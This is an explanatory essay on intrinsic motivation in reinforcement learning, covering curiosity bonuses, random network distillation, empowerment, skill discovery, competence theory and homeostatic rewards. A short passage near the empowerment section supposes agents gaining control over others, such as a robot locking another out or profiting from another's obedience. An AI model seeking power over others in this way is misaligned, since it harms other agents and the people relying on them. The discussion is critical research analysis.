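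Randomness in the agent's controls can cause the same problem as the television. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error ended up walking back and forth between two rooms because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary.

During training, the usual symptom is an intrinsic reward that stays high or rises while the agent's knowledge does not improve. In one experiment by Elmoznino and colleagues, the surprisal reward rose throughout training while predictions from the data the agent had collected got worse. A builder should therefore plot prediction accuracy on separate test cases next to the intrinsic reward.

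### Games without a score, 2016 to 2018

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for curious agents because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and most earlier agents scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues gave their agent a pseudo-count bonus, and it learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points.

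Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, went back to rewarding prediction error but changed what the agent predicts. They trained one network to infer which action the agent had taken between two successive images. Details that the agent neither controls nor is affected by, such as leaves moving in the wind, don't help with this task, so the network tends to discard them. A second network predicts the features that remain, and its error is the reward.

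They tested this in a 3D maze where the only external reward was for finding a vest. When the shortest route was 270 steps, agents without curiosity never learned to find it and curious agents always did, even after white noise replaced 40% of the image. When the route was 350 steps, the curious agents succeeded in 66% of runs. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent with no reward except curiosity crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It could not cross a pit that required 15 to 20 precise key presses.

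Burda and colleagues ran the same kind of agent in 54 environments without giving it a score or a signal that a game had ended. It earned more game points than random play in about three-quarters of the Atari games, and it discovered 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, the rallies became so long that the simulator broke. Game design partly explains this success, because designers make progress lead to new things and death return the player to a familiar start. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random play.

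In the other 2018 paper, Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation. They give one network random settings and never train it. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output for each image the agent sees, and the reward is its remaining error:

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the fixed network and f̂ the trained one. The error is small for familiar images and larger for new ones. Because f(x) depends only on the present image, the agent no longer gets a reward for failing to guess a random next step.

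| Average score | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Venture* | *Private Eye* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Error in predicting the next step | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| No curiosity | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents rewarded for ordinary prediction error did worse than agents with no curiosity bonus, while agents with the new bonus outscored the average human. The best run visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. These results took around two billion frames of play. The method didn't help in *Pitfall!*, where no agent found a positive reward.

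The agents also had trouble with long-term plans. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of opening nearer doors for immediate points. The agents rarely did this. Once they had collected the points they could get reliably, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments remained novel because agents seldom survive long enough to see many of them.

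### Remedies since 2018

Each of these fixes still fails on some version of the noisy TV. The features that Pathak and colleagues used discard noise that the agent cannot influence, but as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts, they fail if the agent has a remote control. Pressing the button changes the picture, so training favors keeping the picture in the features. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), an agent using random network distillation carried a noisy television that it could watch at any time, and the static still gave the highest intrinsic reward. This is probably because every frame of static is a new image, even though the fixed network's output for it isn't random. Adding a memory, so that the agent got reward only for unfamiliar kinds of surprise, weakened the attraction but didn't remove it.

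Other researchers estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it, which would leave no reward for the coin. Another option is to train several models and reward the agent when their predictions differ. Their predictions for the alternating screen differ until they have learned it, but their predictions for the coin all converge to ½. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) trains its features to be similar for neighbouring frames, so that random pictures are all represented by the same predictable average.

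Random network distillation has become a routine tool. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) also trains the target network instead of leaving it random. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), which studies forgetting rather than curiosity, uses the 2018 bonus for its agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Curiosity in language models

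Some recent systems use a language model to rate what is worth exploring. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, combined a novelty bonus with a score from 0 to 10 that a language model gave each new state in a small world with a key and a door. They call both rewards intrinsic, but the score is extrinsic because it is based on whether the state helps the agent reach its assigned goal, and a new task would require a new prompt. They report that the combination improved performance significantly, but they ran each version only three times. The best run used the novelty bonus alone, and in one run of each version the agent learned almost nothing.

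Language models might be more useful for reducing the computation needed to measure learning progress. Through in-context learning, a model's predictions often improve as its prompt fills with observations, even though its weights stay fixed. Without retraining the model, an agent could measure what it learned from an observation by comparing the model's predictions with and without that observation in the prompt.

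Elmoznino and colleagues examined whether this works. Their proposed reward adds up how much better the model predicts everything that comes later with the observation than with it masked. For the coin of unknown bias, this reward averages 0.08 bits when there is only one later toss to predict, and approaches the correct 0.28 bits as the number of later tosses grows. They compare it with Schmidhuber's measure, which has the model predict the same toss again after seeing it and gives 0.42 bits, which is too high.

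They also prove that when each state leads to the next with some randomness, no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions always equals the information gain. For example, seeing where a ball is helps an agent predict where it will be next, even if the agent already knows the laws of motion. The comparison counts this as learning. This problem does not arise when trials are independent, as with coin tosses or separate experiments.

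Their three tests were all of the independent kind. In the first, agents chose where to measure an unknown function, and some regions gave very noisy readings. Agents with a surprisal reward sought out the noise and did worse than agents that chose at random. Agents with either of the other two rewards did as well as agents trained directly on the test score. The second test was *Mastermind*, the code-breaking game. All the rewards worked well until the researchers introduced a colour that scrambled the feedback, after which agents with the surprisal reward again did worse than random play. The third, a game of stones and potions, gave similar results.

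This is good evidence that a fixed sequence model can supply a curiosity signal, but only in favourable conditions. The predictors were models trained for each game, not general-purpose chatbots. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models are often poorly calibrated, and that a predictor trained on random behaviour may fail on the unusual data a curious agent collects.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) rejects the claim that language-model agents are already curious because they try many ideas. Raising the randomness of a model's output, or generating a hundred answers and keeping the best, changes how the agent samples from a fixed distribution but doesn't give it a better model of its surroundings. Some training methods give a "curiosity" bonus when the model's own text is improbable, but this improbability doesn't measure anything about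 the world.

Some researchers call an agent curious only if it predicts how the environment will respond, improves those predictions during the episode, chooses actions that it expects will improve them, and keeps what it learns after that information has left the prompt. For open-ended curiosity, the agent must also choose what to investigate. The researchers propose a test for each of the first four conditions. To test the third, an experimenter gives the agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task. A curious agent should prefer the most informative action, and this preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the intrinsic signal.

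One reply is that in-context learning already improves an agent's predictions during an episode. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this, but point out that the agent still chooses its actions to complete the task. This seems right, and the most important condition seems to be that the agent acts in order to learn. The requirement that memory be lasting is less convincing, since a person who cannot form new long-term memories can still be curious during a conversation.

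The paper assesses published designs and reports no new experiments, so it cannot rule out curiosity in a model whose inner workings nobody has tested. It does find systems that come close to curiosity. WorldLLM, for example, keeps a set of written hypotheses about its environment, revises them based on what happens, and seeks out events they predict badly. Its designers also tried rewarding learning progress, but this did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

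### Knowledge for its own sake?

Much of this research treats exploration as a means to an end. Pathak and colleagues describe curiosity as a way to learn skills that may help the agent get rewards later. The count bonus was designed for the same purpose. Bellemare and colleagues show that immediate information gain is never more than 1/N̂, and they cite a proof that a bonus which shrinks that fast cannot guarantee near-optimal performance on a task. To get the guarantee, the builder has to use 1/√N, which gives rare states a larger bonus than the information in them would justify. The extra bonus is there for task performance, so an agent that valued only knowledge would not need it.

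The designer's purpose may differ from what the agent seeks, which can be tested by offering the agent information that cannot affect any later reward. If no later reward depends on the coin of unknown bias, an agent that explores only for the sake of later reward should give up nothing to see a toss, while an agent rewarded for information gain will give up as much as 0.28 bits are worth to it. In this sense the second agent seeks information for its own sake. So did the agents that Burda and colleagues ran without any score, since they had no later reward to prepare for.

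*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes similar tests with monkeys. A monkey was about to receive either a large or a small reward, with equal probability. It could first look at a pattern that revealed which reward was coming or at one that revealed nothing. Neither choice changed the odds, yet monkeys preferred the informative pattern and would even give up some juice to see it.

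The formulas in this section don't explain that preference. Once a monkey knows what the patterns mean, seeing one teaches it nothing more about how the world works, so learning progress is zero for both choices. Rewarding prediction error would favour the uninformative choice. If the patterns are equally likely, that choice produces two surprises of 1 bit each, first the pattern and then the juice, while the informative choice produces only the first. The monkeys apparently wanted to know the present state of the world, and to know it sooner. A builder who wants this kind of curiosity has to reward information about that state as well as about the world's rules.

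Some of these agents also probably do not seek knowledge. An agent rewarded for prediction error gets the most reward when its predictions stay wrong. An agent that uses random network distillation looks for images on which one network fails to imitate another, and the second network contains no facts about the world. Rewards for learning progress and information gain are much closer to a desire to find out. They explain why a child abandons both a toy it has mastered and one it cannot make sense of, and they fit the finding that infants prefer to look at things of intermediate complexity.

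Even so, these measures ignore what the information is about. An agent rewarded for information gain values 0.28 bits about a coin as much as 0.28 bits about whether a bridge will hold. Oudeyer and colleagues note that for people and animals, the value of information depends on what it means. The best of these models therefore represent a general desire to learn, but don't represent wanting to know the answer to a particular question.

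## Reward the agent for control and competence

Researchers have also rewarded agents for what they can do, not only for what they learn. Some of these rewards measure an agent's control over its surroundings, and others measure its skill.

### Empowerment

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) suggest in *Empowerment* that people have a general preference for being prepared, which would explain why they would rather be rich than poor and free than in prison. In the paper's opening example, most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never compared the lives they might lead with and without one.

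In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a way to measure this. They treat an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by choosing an action, and receives it in whatever its sensors read afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which means the most information it can carry:

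E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present state, A is the action, S′ is the next observation, and p(a) stands for the probabilities with which the agent might choose its actions.

Suppose a robot stands on a three-by-three grid and can sense which cell it is in. It can move up, down, left or right, but a move into an outer wall leaves it where it was. From the central cell, the four moves lead to four different cells, so the robot's empowerment there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit walls, so the robot can end up in only three cells, including the corner itself, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about.

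Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. Suppose one button turns a lamp red and another turns it green, but each button produces the other's color 10% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the friend who misreports one coin toss in ten, so the robot's empowerment is about 0.53 bits, which it reaches by pressing the buttons equally often.

Control counts toward an agent's empowerment only if the agent can sense the result. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron fire. If the person never perceives any effect of the firing, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment.

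Klyubin and colleagues also calculated the empowerment of an agent near a box on an endless grid. They used the same formula in each case, and it has no term for boxes. This agent could stay put as well as move, and it chose five actions in a row. Without a box, it could reach 61 cells from anywhere, which is 5.93 bits. A fixed box lowered this to as little as 5.86 bits nearby, because it blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also choose where the box ended up. But if the agent could not see the movable box, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere again.

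### Why the definition takes a maximum

Taking the maximum makes the formula measure the control an agent could exercise from its present state, whatever its habits are. Without the maximum, the formula would measure only the control the agent happens to exercise. A robot that always moves left from the central cell sends 0 bits, because its next position is never in doubt, although it could have gone to three other cells. A robot that presses the red button nine times out of ten sends only about 0.21 bits through the unreliable buttons. Klyubin and colleagues point out that mutual information depends on how the sender chooses its messages, whereas capacity depends on the channel alone.

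The action probabilities that give the most bits are sometimes unequal. If the robot in the corner chooses each of its four moves a quarter of the time, it stays put half the time and reaches each neighbouring cell a quarter of the time, which gives 1.5 bits. It gets the maximum of 1.58 bits by choosing each move into a wall one time in six and each of the other moves one time in three, which makes the three results equally likely.

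When actions are unreliable, researchers usually find these probabilities with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. For each action, calculate in bits how far its results differ from the agent's average results.
3. Multiply the action's probability by 2 to the power of that number, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answer stops changing.

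In the corner, each of the two wall moves scores 1 bit and each of the other two moves scores 2 bits. Multiplying each move's starting probability of ¼ by 2 raised to the power of its score gives ½, ½, 1 and 1, which rescale to ⅙, ⅙, ⅓ and ⅓. The algorithm finds the right answer here in one round, but usually needs more when there is noise.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that these probabilities only describe how the agent could affect the world. The agent does not have to act on them. An agent that seeks empowerment uses them to calculate the empowerment of the states it could reach, then moves towards a state with high empowerment. When Salge and colleagues let such agents alter a world made of blocks, agents with different bodies produced recognisably different structures.

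### How far ahead to look

A builder can also measure empowerment over several steps, by treating each sequence of actions as a single choice and looking only at where the agent ends up. On the nine-cell grid, the number of steps changes which cells are best:

| Steps | Centre | Middle of an edge | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 bits (4 cells) | 2.00 bits (4 cells) | 1.58 bits (3 cells) |
| 2 | 3.17 bits (9 cells) | 2.81 bits (7 cells) | 2.58 bits (6 cells) |
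| 3 | 3.17 bits (9 cells) | 3.17 bits (9 cells) | 3.00 bits (8 cells) |
| 4 | 3.17 bits (9 cells) | 3.17 bits (9 cells) | 3.17 bits (9 cells) |

With a one-step horizon, the robot has no reason to prefer the centre to an edge. With two steps, it prefers the centre. With four, it can reach the whole grid from every cell, so it has no reason to go anywhere.

Klyubin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a maze of 100 cells. With one step, empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in an open cell. With ten steps, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally highest in the cells with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. Empowerment in this maze cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and every cell would reach that limit with a long enough horizon.

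Empowerment measured over a short horizon can also miss control completely. Belikov describes a world where the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. It sees nothing new after the first choice, and after the second it sees only whether the two choices differed. If the agent chose the first number at random and has forgotten it, the second choice alone has no predictable effect, so one-step empowerment is 0 bits at each step. Two-step empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent can determine the result by choosing both numbers together.

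The definition doesn't specify which horizon to use, and long horizons require a lot of computation. An agent with five actions has nearly 10 million possible ten-step sequences. Most published calculations also assume that the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, although it may be able to react to what it sees along the way.

### Guess the action

In large problems, nobody can list every action sequence and its results. One solution is to train a second model to guess the agent's action from the states before and after it, as Pathak and colleagues did for their curious agents. If the agent's actions have distinct effects, the model will usually guess correctly. The reward is

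r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where q is the probability that the model gives to the action the agent really took, and π is the probability with which the agent's policy chose it.

In the central cell, a robot that chooses its moves equally often has π = ¼. The next position reveals the move, so a trained model has q = 1 and the reward is 0 + 2 = 2 bits. In the corner, the two wall moves lead to the same position, so the model gives each a probability of ½. The reward is 1 bit for those moves and 2 bits for the other two. The average is 1.5 bits, the same as the mutual information for equal probabilities. If the robot switches to the probabilities that maximize the mutual information, the reward is 1.58 bits for every move.

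The average reward is a lower bound on the true empowerment. It can be too low because the model predicts poorly or the agent's policy makes poor use of its options. For example, an untrained model that gives each move a probability of ¼ would produce a reward of zero even in the central cell.

Another option is to predict the next state, but Belikov considers this much harder in most environments. A robot with a camera might have only a few possible actions but could see any of an enormous number of images next.

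This way of estimating empowerment requires the builder to add some noise if a robot can turn a joint to any angle and read that angle perfectly, because the channel could otherwise carry unlimited information. The builder also has to limit the range of the agent's movements, or the agent may raise its reward by making bigger and bigger ones. Some other estimators learn to distinguish the real next state from alternatives taken from elsewhere in the agent's experience. Belikov warns that in a strategy game, a model can recognise the next view of the player's base without any information about what the player did. The agent then gets reward for being somewhere predictable. These estimators measure control only if the alternatives are states that the agent could have reached from the same starting point by acting differently.

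### Reward distinguishable skills

An agent can apply the same idea to whole patterns of behaviour. The best-known method is *Diversity Is All You Need*, or DIAYN. At the start of each episode, the program draws a number at random, say from 1 to 8, and gives it to the agent. The agent's policy can depend on this number, and its behaviour under each number counts as a skill. A second model sees the states that the agent visits and tries to guess the number. The agent gets

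r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

where z is the number, q is the probability that the model gives it, and p is the probability of drawing it. With eight equally likely skills, a state that reveals the skill for certain earns 3 bits, and a state that reveals nothing earns 0. DIAYN also rewards randomness in the actions within each skill, so the skills have to differ in where they take the agent.

Agents trained with DIAYN learned to run, walk, hop, flip and glide without any reward for moving forward. An earlier method, Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), predicts the skill from the first and last states and learns which skills are worth choosing in each starting state. In practice, VIC can end up using only a few of its skills. DIAYN avoids this by drawing all skills with equal probability.

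These rewards don't require the skills to be useful. Belikov imagines an agent at the centre of a disc, which it divides into slices, one for each skill. The agent can earn the full reward while staying very close to the centre, as long as the model can distinguish the slices. If the model is given several steps at once, a robot can earn the reward by waving its arms in a different pattern for each skill. DIAYN also discourages two skills from reaching the same state, although a robot might benefit from knowing two ways to put a spoon in a mug. Adding a reward for novelty would push the agent out from the centre of the disc, but DIAYN would still have no rule for combining skills to achieve something.

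### What a powerful agent does with its options

An agent that seeks empowerment may go to the place with the most options and then do nothing with them. Salge and colleagues accept that empowerment is not meant to make an agent explore. An agent whose empowerment is high in a place it knows little about has no reason to investigate further. It also has no reason to go somewhere with fewer options, so a robot that prefers the centre of a maze will not fetch its owner a parcel from a dead end unless it has some other reward for doing so.

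The reward for guessable actions is different because the agent has to keep acting to earn it, but it can get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings. Belikov compares this to people who become addicted to computer games, and adds that a robot with a notebook might fill it with random symbols. Two agents could also earn high rewards by sending each other arbitrary messages and always replying predictably. With 16 possible messages, each exchange would be worth 4 bits, although neither agent would have achieved anything.

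Belikov suggests making actions use up energy, and making the agent's movements less reliable when its energy runs low. The agent would then have to leave its toy to find food, because otherwise it would lose control of its own body. This remedy seems reasonable, but Belikov proposes it as an experiment and has no results yet. The builder would also be solving the problem by changing the environment, while the motive stays the same.

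Empowerment depends as much on the choice of sensors and actions as on the horizon. A lamp the robot can set to any of 16 colours gives it 4 bits of control, twice as much as the central cell of the grid gives in one step. Klyubin and colleagues note that if empowerment guided evolution, an animal living in the dark would keep the ability to produce a flash it could see, whether or not the flash was useful. Empowerment counts options without considering how good they are, and the same problem arises when ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer.

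An agent may also gain control at the expense of others. Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment with examples such as animals striving for dominance and states striving for power. Their rule of thumb for someone who doesn't know what to do is to "choose actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control".

The formula contains no term for anyone else's interests. Suppose the lamp buttons fail 10% of the time because a second robot sometimes interferes with them. The first robot would raise its own empowerment from 0.53 bits to 1 bit by locking the second out of the room. The second robot's loss of control over the lamp would not affect this calculation.

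It is less clear how often agents would behave like this. Belikov guesses from biology that agents seeking their own empowerment might compete, dominate one another or stop communicating, but might also cooperate. Other agents can be useful as well as disruptive, since one that responds reliably to requests increases what the first agent can do. However, the first agent would then benefit from the other's obedience, which is a concern. A builder could instead reward the agent for increasing someone else's empowerment, or the joint empowerment of a group, but would then have to decide whose control matters.

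### Four parts of competence

Control differs from competence. A master key gives a person more control over a building without making them more skilled. The need for competence in Ryan and Deci's theory also includes using and developing abilities. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) argue that the theory uses "competence" to mean four different things, and they match each to rewards that researchers have already used in artificial agents.

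| Part of competence | What a person notices | Formal models |
|---|---|---|
| Effectance | Their action had a consequence, whether or not they intended it | RIDE |
| Skill use | They have a chance to use a skill, or are using one | Learning progress, VIC, DIAYN |
| Task performance | They are doing well at a task they chose, perhaps one that takes skill | RIG, CURIOUS |
| Capacity growth | Their skills are getting stronger or more numerous | Learning progress, VIC, the simulated playroom |

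Lintunen and colleagues match effectance to RIDE, short for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, which gives the agent

r = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

where φ(s) is a summary of the state that keeps mainly the features the agent can influence, and N(s′) is the number of times it has visited the new state. If opening a door changes the summary by 6 units, the agent gets 6 the first time and 3 the fourth time. This fits White's view that effects stop being satisfying once they are familiar, although Lintunen and colleagues note that recent versions of Ryan and Deci's theory do not require novelty.

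The reward is an imperfect match for the feeling of being effective because it depends on what changed, regardless of who changed it. The agent can receive the same reward whether it opens a door itself or somebody else does, but a person would be mistaken to feel effective because somebody else opened a door.

Lintunen and colleagues divide skill use into noticing an opportunity and noticing that one is using a skill. VIC fits the first because it learns which skills give the agent most control from its present state. An agent can also use learning progress to choose which skill to practise, but this method ignores the agent's present situation. DIAYN fits the second because its reward is highest when the current skill is obvious from the state. But it is a stretch to say that a DIAYN agent notices what it is doing, because a separate model identifies the skill and the agent's policy only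 receives a number.

For task performance, RIG (Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals) compresses camera images into a short list of numbers and draws goals from the possible lists. The agent's reward is the negative of its distance from the goal:

r = −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖

where g is the goal. Some versions give certain features more weight than others. An agent that could choose its goals to maximise this reward would always choose to be where it already was. RIG prevents this by drawing the goals at random, so it has no preference for goals that take skill. CURIOUS, which controls a robot arm, does take difficulty into account. It keeps a record of the agent's recent successes with each group of goals and usually picks a group where the success rate is changing quickly. A falling rate counts as much as a rising one, so the agent goes back to skills that it is losing.

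Learning progress is the most direct model of a skill getting stronger. As a model of a growing number of skills, Lintunen and colleagues cite the agent in the simulated playroom, which adds a skill the first time it sees each event its designers marked as important. They admit that the program adds skills automatically and does not reward the agent for having more of them. VIC is a closer model because one term in its reward encourages the agent to keep using a wide range of skills.

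Learning progress appears under both skill use and capacity growth, and CURIOUS also uses it to choose tasks at a suitable level. Lintunen and colleagues take this overlap as some support for treating competence as a single need. That conclusion seems premature, because one agent may get reward for its progress, while another gets reward for success and uses progress only to decide what to practise. The two agents could choose similar tasks while pursuing different things.

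The comparison is more convincing where it exposes assumptions in the psychological theory. An agent must tell its own effects from other changes to seek effectance, and must distinguish its skills from one another to value them. Ryan and Deci's theory does not explain how people do either, but anyone who builds such an agent has to decide how it will do so. Lintunen and colleagues do not test whether their chosen formulas predict when people feel competent, and they call for experiments on people and machines.

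### How hard should a task be?

According to Ryan and Deci's theory, intrinsically motivated people look for optimal challenges, which are neither too easy nor too difficult. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) find that the theory's main texts differ on what this means. A 1985 book says that people prefer tasks at which they have less than a 50% chance of success, while a 2017 book says that they should succeed at the vast majority of tasks.

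Deterding and colleagues show that the answer depends on which part of competence the theory has in mind. Let s(t) be a person's degree of success at attempt t, from 0 to 1. If competence means performing well, satisfaction is

C(t) = s(t)

If it means getting better, satisfaction is

C(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1)

Suppose that each attempt closes a tenth of the gap between a person's present success and perfect success. The two formulas then favour opposite tasks:

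| Task | First attempt | Second attempt | Satisfaction from performance | Satisfaction from growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Already mastered | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Someone should choose the task they have already mastered if they want to perform well, but the hardest task they can learn if they want to improve. When their progress on that task slows, they should switch to a less practised one.

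This may explain why people in several recent studies reported feeling more competent as tasks became easier, yet many people choose very difficult video games and keep playing through repeated failure. Some say they enjoy what they learn from it. Deterding and colleagues point out that the usual questionnaires mostly ask whether people are good at an activity. They found only one item about learning new skills in the widely used general questionnaires. The studies may therefore have missed the satisfaction people get from improving.

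The growth formula gives the hardest task the highest reward only because the model assumes that people learn every task at the same rate. If each attempt at the very hard task closed only a fiftieth of the gap, the gain would be 0.018, and the moderate task would score higher. Beginners often make little progress on very hard tasks, so a reward for growth will probably favour intermediate difficulty, which is close to Ryan and Deci's original claim.

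An agent that chooses its own tasks and is rewarded for success will tend to repeat whatever it already does well. Rewarding improvement instead avoids this, but the agent then earns no reward for using a skill it has perfected. If the skill matters, the builder has to reward its use separately.

### What the match leaves out

In 2002, Ryan and Deci defined competence as "a felt sense of confidence and effectance in action" and explicitly distinguished it from an attained skill. All the formulas here measure some relationship between an agent, its behaviour and its surroundings, and none represents a feeling.

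Deterding and colleagues reply that feelings of competence probably follow real improvement quite closely, since otherwise they would have had little evolutionary use. This is a good reason to use learning progress as a model of when people feel competent. It doesn't show that an agent with the same formula feels anything, because the argument is about creatures that already have such feelings.

The match also leaves out autonomy, which Deterding and colleagues deliberately set aside. In Ryan and Deci's theory, feeling competent sustains intrinsic motivation when people take on a task willingly. A child whose parents force them to practise the piano may improve just as fast as one who loves playing. Both children would then receive the same reward for learning progress, although only one is intrinsically motivated.

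## Derive motives from survival or from keeping options open

A builder who rewards a robot for curiosity, control or skill may also want it to recharge its battery, and must then add another reward and decide how much it counts. Some researchers have looked for a single principle that would produce many motives. Homeostatic reinforcement learning starts from an agent's need to keep its body within healthy limits, the maximum occupancy principle from a tendency to keep future paths open, and active inference from the idea that an agent acts to observe what it prefers to observe.

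### Hunger as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned Hull's theory of drives into a reward function. They describe an animal's internal state H as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose level and temperature. Each quantity has a set point h*, its ideal value. The drive is the distance between the state and the set points:

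D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an outcome such as a meal changes the state by K, the reward is the reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10 units, and a meal supplies 4. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for energy alone is the square of the distance between the animal's energy level and 10.

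| Energy before the meal | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 0 | 16 | −16 |

A meal that is worth a lot to a starving animal harms a full one, because overshooting the set point raises the drive as much as falling short of it. The meal's value also depends on other needs. If the animal with 2 units of energy is also 8 units short of water, the meal is worth only about 25 instead of 48, because thirst accounts for much of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin use this effect to explain why hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and why people don't play chess on an empty stomach.

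An agent rewarded for relief might starve itself to get a larger reward from eating. Suppose its drive is 64 and it can either go straight to the set point or let the drive rise to 100 first. The direct route earns 64. The detour earns −36 and then 100, which also totals 64, so without discounting the agent has no reason to avoid it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour earns only −36 + 90 = 54.

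Keramati and Gutkin prove this in general. For any path that ends at the set point, the total discounted reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The agent cannot change D₀, so when γ is below 1, the path with the most reward is also the one with the smallest discounted sum of drives. They conclude that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same aim, and suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

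The theory also explains why animals act before they have any deficit, which Hull's theory could not. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent with the homeostatic reward learned to do the same, because warming up early reduced its later deviations from normal temperature.

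Hull's theory also implied that food injected into a vein should be rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals estimate how food or drink will affect their bodies from its taste and smell, and that the reward depends on this estimate. This would explain why thirsty animals learned to work for water in the mouth but not for water delivered directly to the stomach, and why animals like saccharine, which has no calories.

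Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their model cannot yet explain the appeal of novelty or social contact, which have no obvious set point. Its reward is extrinsic, like a robot's reward for staying warm. The model describes hunger well, but a builder would have to add curiosity separately.

### Food as a means to keep moving

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, reverse the usual order of explanation. Many theories treat exploration as a way to find food. They treat food as a way to go on exploring. Under their maximum occupancy principle, the agent tries to maximise the variety of its future actions and states:

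V(s) = 𝔼[Σ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))]

Here H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about which state will follow. The weights α and β set how much each counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that only entropy meets a few requirements for measuring how fully an agent occupies its possible paths. The main ones are that an unlikely path must count for more than a likely one, and that a path's total must be the sum of its parts' totals.

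A dead agent can only stay dead, so its entropy is zero at every later step. Death therefore has a value of zero, which is lower than the value of being alive with any choices ahead.

Suppose a robot has enough energy for one more move. One of its four possible moves takes it to a charger, and the other three leave it with a flat battery permanently. Once charged, it can always choose freely among four actions, which gives 2 bits a step. With γ = 0.9, α = 1 and β = 0, that future is worth 20 bits. If the robot chooses its next move at random, it gets 2 bits now and a one in four chance of that future, for a total of 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 bits. If it goes to the charger for certain, it gets no bits now but 0.9 × 20 = 18 bits later. The best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its discounted future value, so the robot misses the charger only about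 once in 87,000 times. After charging, it chooses its actions at random.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated arena of four rooms, each with food in one corner. The agents lost a unit of energy at every step and died when they ran out. The agent that maximised path entropy built up a store of energy, travelled through all four rooms, and went almost directly to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food stayed near one source most of the time, even though the researchers made some of its actions random and matched its lifespan to the first agent's. An agent that always moved at random died before seeing much of the arena. An agent seeking empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, because empowerment rewards having options whether or not the agent uses them.

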